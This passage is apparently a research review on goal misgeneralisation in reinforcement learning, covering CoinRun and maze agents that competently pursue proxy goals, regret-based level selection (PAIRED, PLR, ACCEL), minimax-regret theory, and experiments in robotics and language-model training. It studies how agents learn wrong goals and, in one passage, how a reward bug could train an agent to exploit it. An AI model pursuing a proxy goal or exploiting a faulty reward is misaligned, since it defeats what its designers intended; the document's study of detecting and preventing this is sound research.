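Shah and colleagues found something similar when they changed only the length of the episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, apples give a reward, monsters take one away, and shields destroy monsters but give no reward themselves. Monsters are nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters had gone, and got fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Whatever the layout of the level, the 25-step episodes left out the situation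 in which shields are useless.

### A wall the agent can walk through

In CoinRun, the goals "go right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same behaviour because the wall stops the player. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right.

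PPO's value function, by contrast, gave its highest predictions when the player stood just left of the wall, and lower ones once the player had passed through. In another test, with 950 images from different parts of the levels, a coin's presence made no discernible difference to the predictions. Hilton and colleagues had pointed out that a network could rely on the wall as well as the coin to recognise the end of a level, and this value function seems to have relied on the wall alone.

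The policy and the value function had therefore learned different proxies, even though they shared most of their network. This can happen in PPO because the value function influences the policy only in situations that occur in training. In those situations, the wall is always solid and going right always brings the player closer to it, so a policy of going right agrees with the value function's predictions. Correcting the value function might not be enough, because even if its predictions depended only on the coin, the policy could still learn to go right as long as the coin was always at the wall during training.

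### Lost capability and wrong goals

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it no longer does anything sensible, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalisation. This kind of failure can cause only accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes.

They define the difference with two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the environment. One is that an agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that a "device" is following a fixed rule $d$ that turns observations into actions. Each explanation has a probability:

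$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each reward function or rule. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns a low reward in the changed environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ for its paths.

They tried the definition on four kinds of path in a 20×20 grid:

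| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens on a familiar route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition correctly classifies all four, but the researchers made these paths by hand instead of recording them from trained networks. The devices could also observe only the type of square directly in front of them, so the alternatives did not include a rule such as "at this position, go up", which could explain the second path quite well.

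Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has limited practical use, because sensible prior probabilities for all possible goals are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments. They didn't apply it to their Procgen agents. Instead, they identified the agents' proxies by watching what the agents did and testing alternatives such as the wall.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra training or prompting would be enough. An agent that runs past a coin because it can no longer reach it would not meet this condition.

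Researchers don't always use the term "goal misgeneralisation" this strictly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a readable decision-tree policy trained in a grid world where the goal and the lava never move. When either moves, the agent gets stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but by the definitions above it looks more like a loss of capability.

An agent trained on one fixed layout would probably lack the skills to handle new levels. Procedural generation gives the agent skills that carry over, but if some regularity remains across all the generated levels, the agent can use those skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues list varied training levels as a precondition for goal misgeneralisation.

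### Inside a maze-solving network

The maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained don't all ignore the cheese completely. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the agent trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at a "decision square".

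The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese along the route. The straight-line distance still mattered after controlling for route length. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that looked close in the picture, even though it had to walk the whole route.

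Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. They then looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese's position.

To check whether the network used this information, they copied the 11 channels from one maze into another at 200 decision squares. The swap changed the network's preferred action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though other information also has a small effect.

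The researchers could even redirect the mouse by changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. Setting one value in one channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also detect the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

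In another experiment, researchers measured how the agent's activations change when cheese is added to a maze, then subtracted this difference from its activations while it was playing. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding the difference instead did not make it more likely to go there.

These results show that this agent represents the position of the cheese but sometimes goes to the corner anyway, so an inability to recognise cheese away from the corner doesn't explain its failure.

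### Is it a goal or a shortcut?

The word "goal" may overstate what these agents learn. The CoinRun agent may have learned only to press right and jump over obstacles. An agent with a destination should stop when it gets there, but this one walked through the wall every time. The colour experiments also support this objection, since an agent that responds to bright spots in the green part of an image hardly seems to have a goal.

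Shah and colleagues avoid part of this objection by defining goals in terms of behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as pursuing that goal well. The agent need not represent the goal internally or want to achieve it. By this standard, the CoinRun agent has the goal of getting to the right, just as a chess program has the goal of winning. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other proxies might explain their agent's behaviour.

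With a definition this broad, every shortcut could count as a goal. Calling something a goal is useful only if it helps predict what the agent will do next. In CoinRun, "go right" correctly predicted what would happen at the permeable wall, while "go to the wall" did not. "Go to yellow things" was a worse predictor, since many agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem.

The maze network is the best case for using the word "goal". Researchers can change its representation of where the cheese is without changing its skill at getting through a maze, and the mouse then often reaches the new target. A fixed list of responses to pictures would not allow this. But the goals that Mini and colleagues attribute to the network leave more than one in six of its choices unpredicted, and anyone can explain a surprising choice afterwards by adding another goal.

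It therefore seems reasonable to call a pattern of competent behaviour a "goal", provided that researchers treat each proposed goal as a hypothesis and test it with further changes to the environment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on a much larger scale than the original experiments. It compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 changed environments, and examines whether an agent's training predicts its behaviour there. Such work is needed because Langosco and colleagues, and in most cases Shah and colleagues, designed their environments to produce the failure. Their results show that it can happen, but give little evidence of how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

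## Can training find the rare levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one?

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, they already knew its position was the problem. A designer who hasn't noticed the regularity can't break it on purpose. However, a broad generator may produce a few levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one by accident, and a training method that identified those levels could train the agent on them more often.

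Regret offers a way to find these levels. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret in that maze, even if the designer doesn't know that the mouse has learned to seek corners. Several methods already choose training levels by regret, but researchers developed them to teach agents skills that random levels seldom require.

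### An adversary that designs levels

A generator that scatters blocks at random will almost never produce a maze with long corridors, so domain randomisation gives an agent little practice in such mazes. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted a second network to design harder levels. If this designer is simply rewarded whenever the agent fails, it learns to make the goal unreachable, and the agent learns nothing.

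Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses three networks. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, the antagonist is a second agent, and the adversary designs the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze one object at a time, first placing the agent's start, then the goal, then the blocks.
2. Both agents play the maze several times.
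3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and reinforcement learning updates all three.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the adversary's reward is the difference, 0.6. In a maze without a route to the goal, both agents score 0, so the adversary also gets 0. Discounting gives quick solutions a higher return than slow ones, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

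Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes, with five networks per method and ten attempts each. Agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts on a maze called Labyrinth and 18% on one called Maze. Agents trained with domain randomisation never succeeded on either. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their return succeeded in 10% of attempts on Labyrinth and none on Maze. Domain randomisation also did well on easier tests, such as four rooms with nearly straight routes, so PAIRED's advantage appeared mainly on tests that required long, winding routes.

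PAIRED depends on the antagonist to show what is achievable, so if both agents fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* also reports that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often exploited differences between the two agents and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) has no designer. It chooses among levels that an ordinary generator has already made, so it needs only their seeds. *Prioritized Level Replay* presents it as a way to learn faster and generalise better from a given set of levels. After each episode, PLR scores the level by how far off the value function's predictions were:

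$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left|\hat{V}_t - V_t\right|,$$

where $V_t$ is the return predicted at step $t$ and $\hat{V}_t$ is a better estimate calculated after the episode. For the next episode, PLR either takes a new level or replays an old one, which it draws from a mixture of two distributions:

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}} + \rho\,P_{\text{stale}}.$$

$P_{\text{stale}}$ favours levels the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. $P_{\text{score}}$ ranks the levels by score and gives the level at rank $k$ a weight proportional to $k^{-1/\beta}$. The Procgen experiments used $\rho = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With this $\beta$, the weights were proportional to $k^{-10}$, so the top-ranked level got 99.9% of $P_{\text{score}}$. But the ranking keeps changing, because each replay updates the level's score.

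Agents trained with PLR on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game had returns on unseen levels that were on average 28% higher than those of agents trained with uniform sampling, which is domain randomisation over the same 200 levels. The improvement was statistically significant in ten of the sixteen games. BigFish, where the return was 3.7 with uniform sampling and 10.9 with PLR, accounts for 12 of the 28 percentage points. In Maze, the return was 5.5 with both methods.

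A large value error is only a rough sign of regret. If the agent fails a level every time, the value function learns to predict the failure, and the level's score drops although the regret is still high. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out that PLR in this form has no guarantee about worst-case performance, and modifies it to provide one. The modified version, robust PLR, scores levels by estimated regret. The agent attempts new levels so that their regret can be estimated, but it trains only on replayed levels, so randomly drawn levels no longer dilute the selected ones.

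ACCEL adds editing to this procedure. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small changes to the level, such as adding or removing a wall. It then estimates the agent's regret in the new version and keeps it if the regret is high. Repeated edits can turn simple starting levels into complicated ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* emphasises that ACCEL trains a single agent and needs only one desktop graphics processor. ACCEL is the method that did much better than training on random levels in the 51×51 mazes described earlier.

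In theory, PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL all produce a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the level selector can gain by changing its strategy alone. Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why a high average return permits the wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent with the wrong goal can satisfy this objective, even when some of the training levels separate the right goal from the wrong one.

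The first theorem counts a level as distinguishing only if a perfect policy for the proxy can fall more than $C$ short of the best return under the true goal. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing. Because training is never perfect, suppose also that it can end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return in deployment.

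In the non-distinguishing levels, a perfect policy for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal, so it loses nothing. In the distinguishing levels, which make up a share $\alpha$ of the total, it loses at most 1 per level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

For example, let 2% of the training levels and 90% of the deployment levels be distinguishing, and let the best return be 1 in every level. Three policies then compare as follows:

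| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Regret in its worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Goes for the cheese, but fails 2% of attempts in every level | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the corner, and gets nothing if the cheese is elsewhere | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1 |

The second and third policies have the same training score. A researcher who accepts any policy scoring within 0.02 of the best would accept both, although one fails in 90% of deployment levels.

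The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable, but not that training will find it. In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of levels to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one to prevent this. The number of distinguishing levels an agent needs also depends on which goal its network learns more easily and how long it trains, since longer training usually makes $\varepsilon$ smaller.

### Why a limit on regret rules it out

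Using the notation from earlier, the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $c$ is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} G_R(\pi', c) - G_R(\pi, c).$$

The second theorem concerns agents trained to minimise their expected regret under the worst possible distribution of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\Lambda}\left[\text{Reg}(\pi, c)\right].$$

This is minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions with unknown probabilities. Since $\Lambda$ may put all its weight on one level, the inner maximum is the agent's highest regret on any single level.

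If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts perfectly in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture, whatever its share of distinguishing levels. With a tolerance of 0.02, the second policy in the table passes and the third fails, because its regret is 1 wherever the cheese is away from the corner. This criterion applies however rare those levels are in training, and it doesn't require knowing what the proxy goal is.

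Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must satisfy the minimax-regret criterion. Other training methods might find such a policy, but it would also satisfy this criterion.

The result follows almost by definition, because a policy that does well in every level also does well in any mixture of them. The theorem assumes that training has found such a policy, which is the difficult part. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far it falls short of the true maximum.

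It also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. In one group of levels, for example, the cheese might be behind one of two identical doors, with time to open only one. Whatever the agent does, its regret will be at least 0.5 in some of these levels. The worst case can't get below 0.5, so a policy with a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes still meets the criterion, even though it could have had none there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement, similar to work by Beukman and colleagues (2024), that would keep reducing regret in other levels after the worst case stops improving. The problem matters for games like CoinRun, where the agent sees only the area around the player.

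### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13×13 grid to find out how close existing methods come to the ideal. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, and the agent sees the whole grid. One generator makes ordinary training levels and another makes mostly distinguishing ones, so the researchers could set the share of distinguishing levels anywhere from 0.001% to 10%. They also trained agents on only one kind or the other.

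| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish in the same place | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

In the two cheese games, agents trained for 200 million steps. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the game got a new level in every round of training, domain randomisation used about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, that included nearly 16,000 distinguishing levels, but agents in the corner game still learned to go to the corner. They were still skilled, since they did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

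With robust PLR or ACCEL, 1% was enough in the corner game, and some versions succeeded with less. In nearly every case, distinguishing levels made up a much larger share of the levels these methods selected than of the levels generated, as the theory predicts for an agent that keeps failing them.

ACCEL was the most reliable method when given the exact regret, preventing goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every positive share tested. At the smallest share, by the same estimate as before, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels during a whole run of either cheese game. ACCEL can edit each one to make many similar levels, whereas robust PLR can only replay those it has.

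These methods take longer because they also play levels that the agent doesn't train on. In the cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. The extra computing time doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomisation to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising. At smaller shares, they still did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

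The thresholds depend heavily on details of the games. In the dish game, the researchers put six identical copies of the map that marks the dish in the agent's input, but only one of the map that marks the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. With only one copy of the dish map, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. More copies made it much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. A figure such as 1% or 10% is therefore a poor guide to how many distinguishing levels another environment would need.

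Some of the agents that passed still failed on certain levels. For the corner game, the researchers tested a network from each training method on one maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Networks from the better methods handled more positions, but some still failed at a few, so a good average over distinguishing levels doesn't guarantee a low worst-case regret.

### Levels the generator cannot make

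Robust PLR can only select from the levels the generator produces, so it cannot find distinguishing levels if the generator never makes them, as in standard CoinRun. ACCEL has the same limitation if its edits never change the property that makes a level distinguishing. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL change walls and starting positions but not move the cheese away from the corner, so it could copy distinguishing levels but not create them.

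When edits could move the cheese to random places, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even though the generator never produced a distinguishing level. But someone had to make the cheese's position editable. This is less demanding than knowing that the corner will become a proxy goal, because a designer can make many properties editable without knowing which matter. Edits still can't change any property that nobody thought to make editable.

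Regret-based selection can make better use of limited variation in the training levels than random sampling can. In another experiment in the corner game, the training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one had the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Domain randomisation failed for every size of region, but the regret-based methods succeeded in some cases.

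Learned world models, such as the one Güzel and colleagues combined with PLR, still depend on the generator, because their imagined episodes all start from recorded pictures. If the cheese is in the corner in every picture, PLR can't select an episode with the cheese elsewhere unless the model happens to produce one.

The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose a designer wants the player to get the coin but programs the game to reward reaching the end wall. An agent that runs past a moved coin then has no regret, so searching for high-regret levels won't reveal the problem. Mistakes that affect only a few unusual levels could be worse. If a bug rewards the mouse for pushing against a certain arrangement of walls, an agent that ignores this arrangement has high measured regret there, so the method will select such levels and train the agent to exploit the bug.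 Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function is most likely to be wrong in rare levels, and leave the problem to future work.

### Estimating the best possible return

The exact regret in the gridworld experiments came from a program that solved each level. In the cheese games, it only had to find the shortest route. For keys and chests, it compared 21,600 orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests. Nobody has a program like this for most environments, and where one exists, there is less need to train an agent.

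A practical estimate of regret, called "max-latest", subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in keys and chests. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance. The estimate of the best possible return is then too low, and so is the estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility worsened the problem, because editing spreads whatever kind of level the faulty estimate scores highly. The same bias affected Robust PLR less.

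An alternative is to select levels by learnability, as Rutherford and colleagues (2024) do. For a task that the agent either completes or fails, with success probability $p$, a simple measure of learnability is $p(1-p)$. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Here is how the measures compare for a mouse that has learned to go to the corner, ignoring discounting:

| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Max-latest estimate | Learnability |
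|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes reached by accident | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither practical measure distinguishes the third maze, which is exactly the kind of level the agent needs, from the fourth, from which it can learn nothing. The second maze's learnability score is only 0.09, but that would rank near the top once the agent has mastered the ordinary mazes. Learnability might therefore work if the agent sometimes reaches the cheese by chance. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody had studied it as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

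Selecting levels only because the agent fails on them would not solve the problem, since some levels are unsolvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried adversaries that selected the levels with the lowest return. For most training mixtures, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels that the generator produced. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels. Selection by regret quickly removed the unsolvable mazes, because the best achievable return in them is zero.

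Random rewards can also inflate both the max-latest estimate and learnability. If a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, the highest return so far is soon 1 and the average stays at 0.5. The max-latest estimate then stays at 0.5 and learnability at 0.25, although the agent has nothing to learn. A method that uses either measure may keep training the agent on such levels.

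Recent work continues to use approximate scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes PLR as widely adopted and names MaxMC and positive value loss as typical scores. MaxMC resembles the max-latest estimate, while positive value loss counts only the moments when outcomes are better than the value function predicted. Güzel and colleagues use a score of the second kind because they consider unexpectedly good outcomes especially valuable for learning.

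Positive value loss seems a poor choice for detecting a proxy goal. Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.9 as the mouse approaches the corner, then 0.1 when the corner turns out to be empty. The error is about −0.8, and a score that counts only positive errors leaves it out. PLR's original score would count it, at least until the value function learns to predict the low return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test either score, so this remains a prediction. Their suggestions for a better estimate include training a separate network to find the best return in each level, as PAIRED does with its antagonist.

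### Asking an expert

If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent will first encounter one in use. *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that try to detect unfamiliar situations and can then ask an expert, at a cost, which action is best. Unlike with the regret-based methods, nobody has to generate the distinguishing level in advance, but the expert must be available in time and know the intended goal.

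An agent should ask when $qL > k$, where $q$ is the probability that its own choice is wrong, $L$ is the penalty for a mistake and $k$ is the penalty for asking. With $L = 1$ and $k = 0.05$, it should ask whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Estimating $q$ is hard because an agent with a proxy goal may have no sign that anything is wrong. For instance, the CoinRun value function that Langosco and colleagues examined showed no sign of depending on the coin, so an alarm based on it would hardly react to a coin in an unusual place.

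Comparing several networks, as LEEP and ExpGen do, would help only if the networks had learned different goals. If all of them had learned to go right, they would choose the same actions with high confidence and run past the coin. The agents in the colour experiments often preferred different objects, so disagreement between them could have prompted a useful question about which object was the goal.

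An expert's answers could also supply the missing training data. Once the expert has directed the mouse to cheese away from the corner, the designer has a level that distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one and can add it to the training set. ACCEL could then make variations of it, if the designer can reproduce the level in the simulator and the reward there is correct.

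## Do the findings hold in robotics, 3D worlds and the training of language models?

Small games suit this research because generating a new level takes almost no computing and a training run takes only hours. Experiments with robots, 3D houses and language models need far more resources, so fewer of them vary one property at a time. When they do, the results mostly match those from games. The clearest exception is in tasks presented as images.

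### Robots and 3D worlds

With ordinary domain randomisation, the designer of a robot simulator has to guess a range for each property, such as friction. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) let the training software set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), starts with one fixed simulator setting and widens a property's range whenever the policy does well enough at the edge of that range. For instance, if the policy does well enough at friction values of 0.9 and 1.1, the range might grow to 0.8–1.2. The environments therefore get harder as the policy improves. Policies trained only in simulation solved a Rubik's cube with a real five-fingered hand, and Akkaya and colleagues report that ADR greatly improved the transfer to reality.

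Policies with memory also showed signs of adapting during the test. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent in an unfamiliar level should be able to try actions and remember the results. For example, a policy controlling a robot hand can find out how slippery a cube is only by turning it. ADR still widens the ranges of only those properties that someone thought to include.

The closest 3D equivalent of the CoinRun curve comes from *ProcTHOR* (2022), which generates houses full of interactive objects. Each agent trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 houses until it succeeded in 80% of training episodes. On AI2-iTHOR, an older set of hand-made rooms, the agents' zero-shot success rates were 28.7%, 42.0%, 53.0% and 64.9%. Each tenfold increase in houses added about 11 to 13 percentage points, with no sign of levelling off at 10,000.

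Results on the other three test sets are less consistent. On two of them, agents trained on 1,000 houses did worse than agents trained on 100. On the hardest, agents scored 10.4% after training on 100 houses and 9.7% after training on 10,000. These results could be due to chance, or the test buildings may differ from the generated houses in ways that adding more houses doesn't cover. The agents also trained to a fixed level of success rather than for a fixed time, so those with more houses may have trained for longer.

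In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained agents in XLand, which generates both 3D worlds and the multiplayer games played in them. Each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, all of which were also impossible for people. Changing the goal from game to game removes the simplest proxy goals, such as always running to the same place. But worlds, games and opponents all varied together, so the result doesn't show which kind of variety mattered.

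In 2026, Jestel and colleagues ran their navigation policies on a real wheeled robot without retraining. The policy trained on all four map generators drove reliably through a cluttered arena but failed at a dead end in a maze-like layout. Mazes had also been its weak point in simulation. A version with memory handled the dead end.

### Puzzles with automatic checkers

In pre-training, a language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, rewarding each correct answer. Good questions are expensive, and Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) note in *RLVE* that one set of about 103,000 mathematics problems took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. A model can also stop improving once it has learned all it can from a fixed set of questions.

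A generator can supply endless questions, provided that a program can check the answers. Zeng and colleagues define each kind of task as

$$E = (I, \mathcal{P}, R),$$

where $I$ is a text template, $\mathcal{P}$ is a problem generator and $R$ is a checker that turns an answer into a reward. In their sorting task, the generator picks random numbers, the template asks the model to put them in order, and the checker compares the answer with the output of a sorting program. Each puzzle corresponds to a level, and each kind of task corresponds to a game such as CoinRun.

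The checker can verify an answer without being able to solve the puzzle. For Sudoku, the generator fills in a complete grid and blanks out some cells, and the checker only tests whether an answer obeys the rules. For integration, the generator writes a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original. This works even when the integral is very hard to solve, because differentiating is mechanical.

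Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 such tasks by hand, each with an adjustable difficulty. Training starts at the easiest setting of each task and adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% of the current hardest puzzles right, much as ADR widens its ranges. The learning algorithm has the model attempt each puzzle several times and discards any puzzle on which all attempts earn the same reward. With $n$ independent attempts and success probability $p$, a puzzle survives with probability

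$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts at a puzzle, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% when the success rate $p$ is 0.5, but only 8% when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. With two attempts, the chance is $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the learnability score that some methods use to select game levels. A fixed range of difficulties therefore includes many puzzles that are too easy or too hard to be useful. In joint training on 256 tasks, a fixed range of 0 to 20 did worse than the adaptive scheme, although the adaptive scheme had only reached difficulties between 0 and 12.

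### More puzzles or more kinds of puzzle?

A single task can generate unlimited puzzles, so researchers can vary the number of tasks without running short of data. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their tasks for testing, with 50 puzzles from each. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the other tasks, with the same training set-up each time. For all four models, accuracy on the test tasks rose with the number of training tasks. A model trained on 256 tasks gets far less practice on each one, so the variety more than made up for that loss.

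However, they used only one series of task sets, each containing the smaller ones. The single task in the smallest set may have been a poor choice. Results from a single set of CoinRun levels similarly depend on which levels it contains.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) includes a smaller experiment that holds the number of problems constant. One model trained on 20,000 coding problems of a single type, and another trained on 20,000 problems spread over four types. The second did better on two mathematics tests, which neither had trained for. Only one of the four types was tried on its own, so another might have done as well as the mixture.

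*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar trend for models that learn to use software tools. Performance on a standard test rose as the number of training environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85, though the second gain was smaller. The larger sets probably also contained more tasks, so the gains could come from the variety of environments or the number of tasks.

Adding kinds of task can also fail to help. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 kinds of task that a model has to solve from images. With the total amount of computation fixed, performance moved up and down as they added kinds. These are the scores on held-out kinds for models of two sizes (4 and 8 billion parameters), as success rates for tasks with one step and normalised returns for tasks with several:

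| Training tasks | 4B, one step | 4B, several steps | 8B, one step | 8B, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 kinds | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 random kinds | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected kinds | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Thirty well-chosen kinds beat all 200 in every column. To choose them, Zhu and colleagues had another model break recorded attempts down into abilities, such as identifying the target's position. They then added one kind at a time, favouring those that required new abilities and penalising those that resembled a kind already chosen. A further penalty applied to conflict, which they measured from the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$, the directions in which two tasks push the network's weights:

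$$\max(0, -\cos(g_i, g_j)).$$

If two tasks' gradients point in opposite directions, learning one task partly undoes the other. Without the conflict penalty, the smaller model's average relative gain on held-out kinds dropped from 40.3% to 2.8%.

The images seem to cause much of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues made a text version of one set of tasks and compared separate models for each task with one model trained on all of them. Joint training lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2 with images, but only from 70.4 to 69.5 in text. This may be why Zeng and colleagues, whose tasks were all text, saw steady improvement. Training time may also explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may not have had enough training, and 200 kinds of task share the same training budget as 30. *TRON* (2026), a suite of 520 generated kinds of visual task, would allow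 a larger test with longer training.

### Generating whole games and research problems

Writing a new generator by hand takes work, which limits how many kinds of environment there are. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a short description of a game into a single JavaScript file, with a function that builds a level from a seed. A script then plays the same random actions in two copies of the game and checks that both produce identical pictures. All the games in their experiments passed on the first attempt. The check doesn't show whether the game is the one the designer had in mind, so someone still has to play it.

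They made copies of all sixteen Procgen games and eight Atari games, then used further prompts to create variants. One variant replaced the small pyramid that the player hops around on with a flat map too large for the screen. A researcher could similarly ask for a version of CoinRun with the coin somewhere else. This would make it much easier to test for a proxy goal that the researcher already suspects, but it wouldn't identify which goals to test for.

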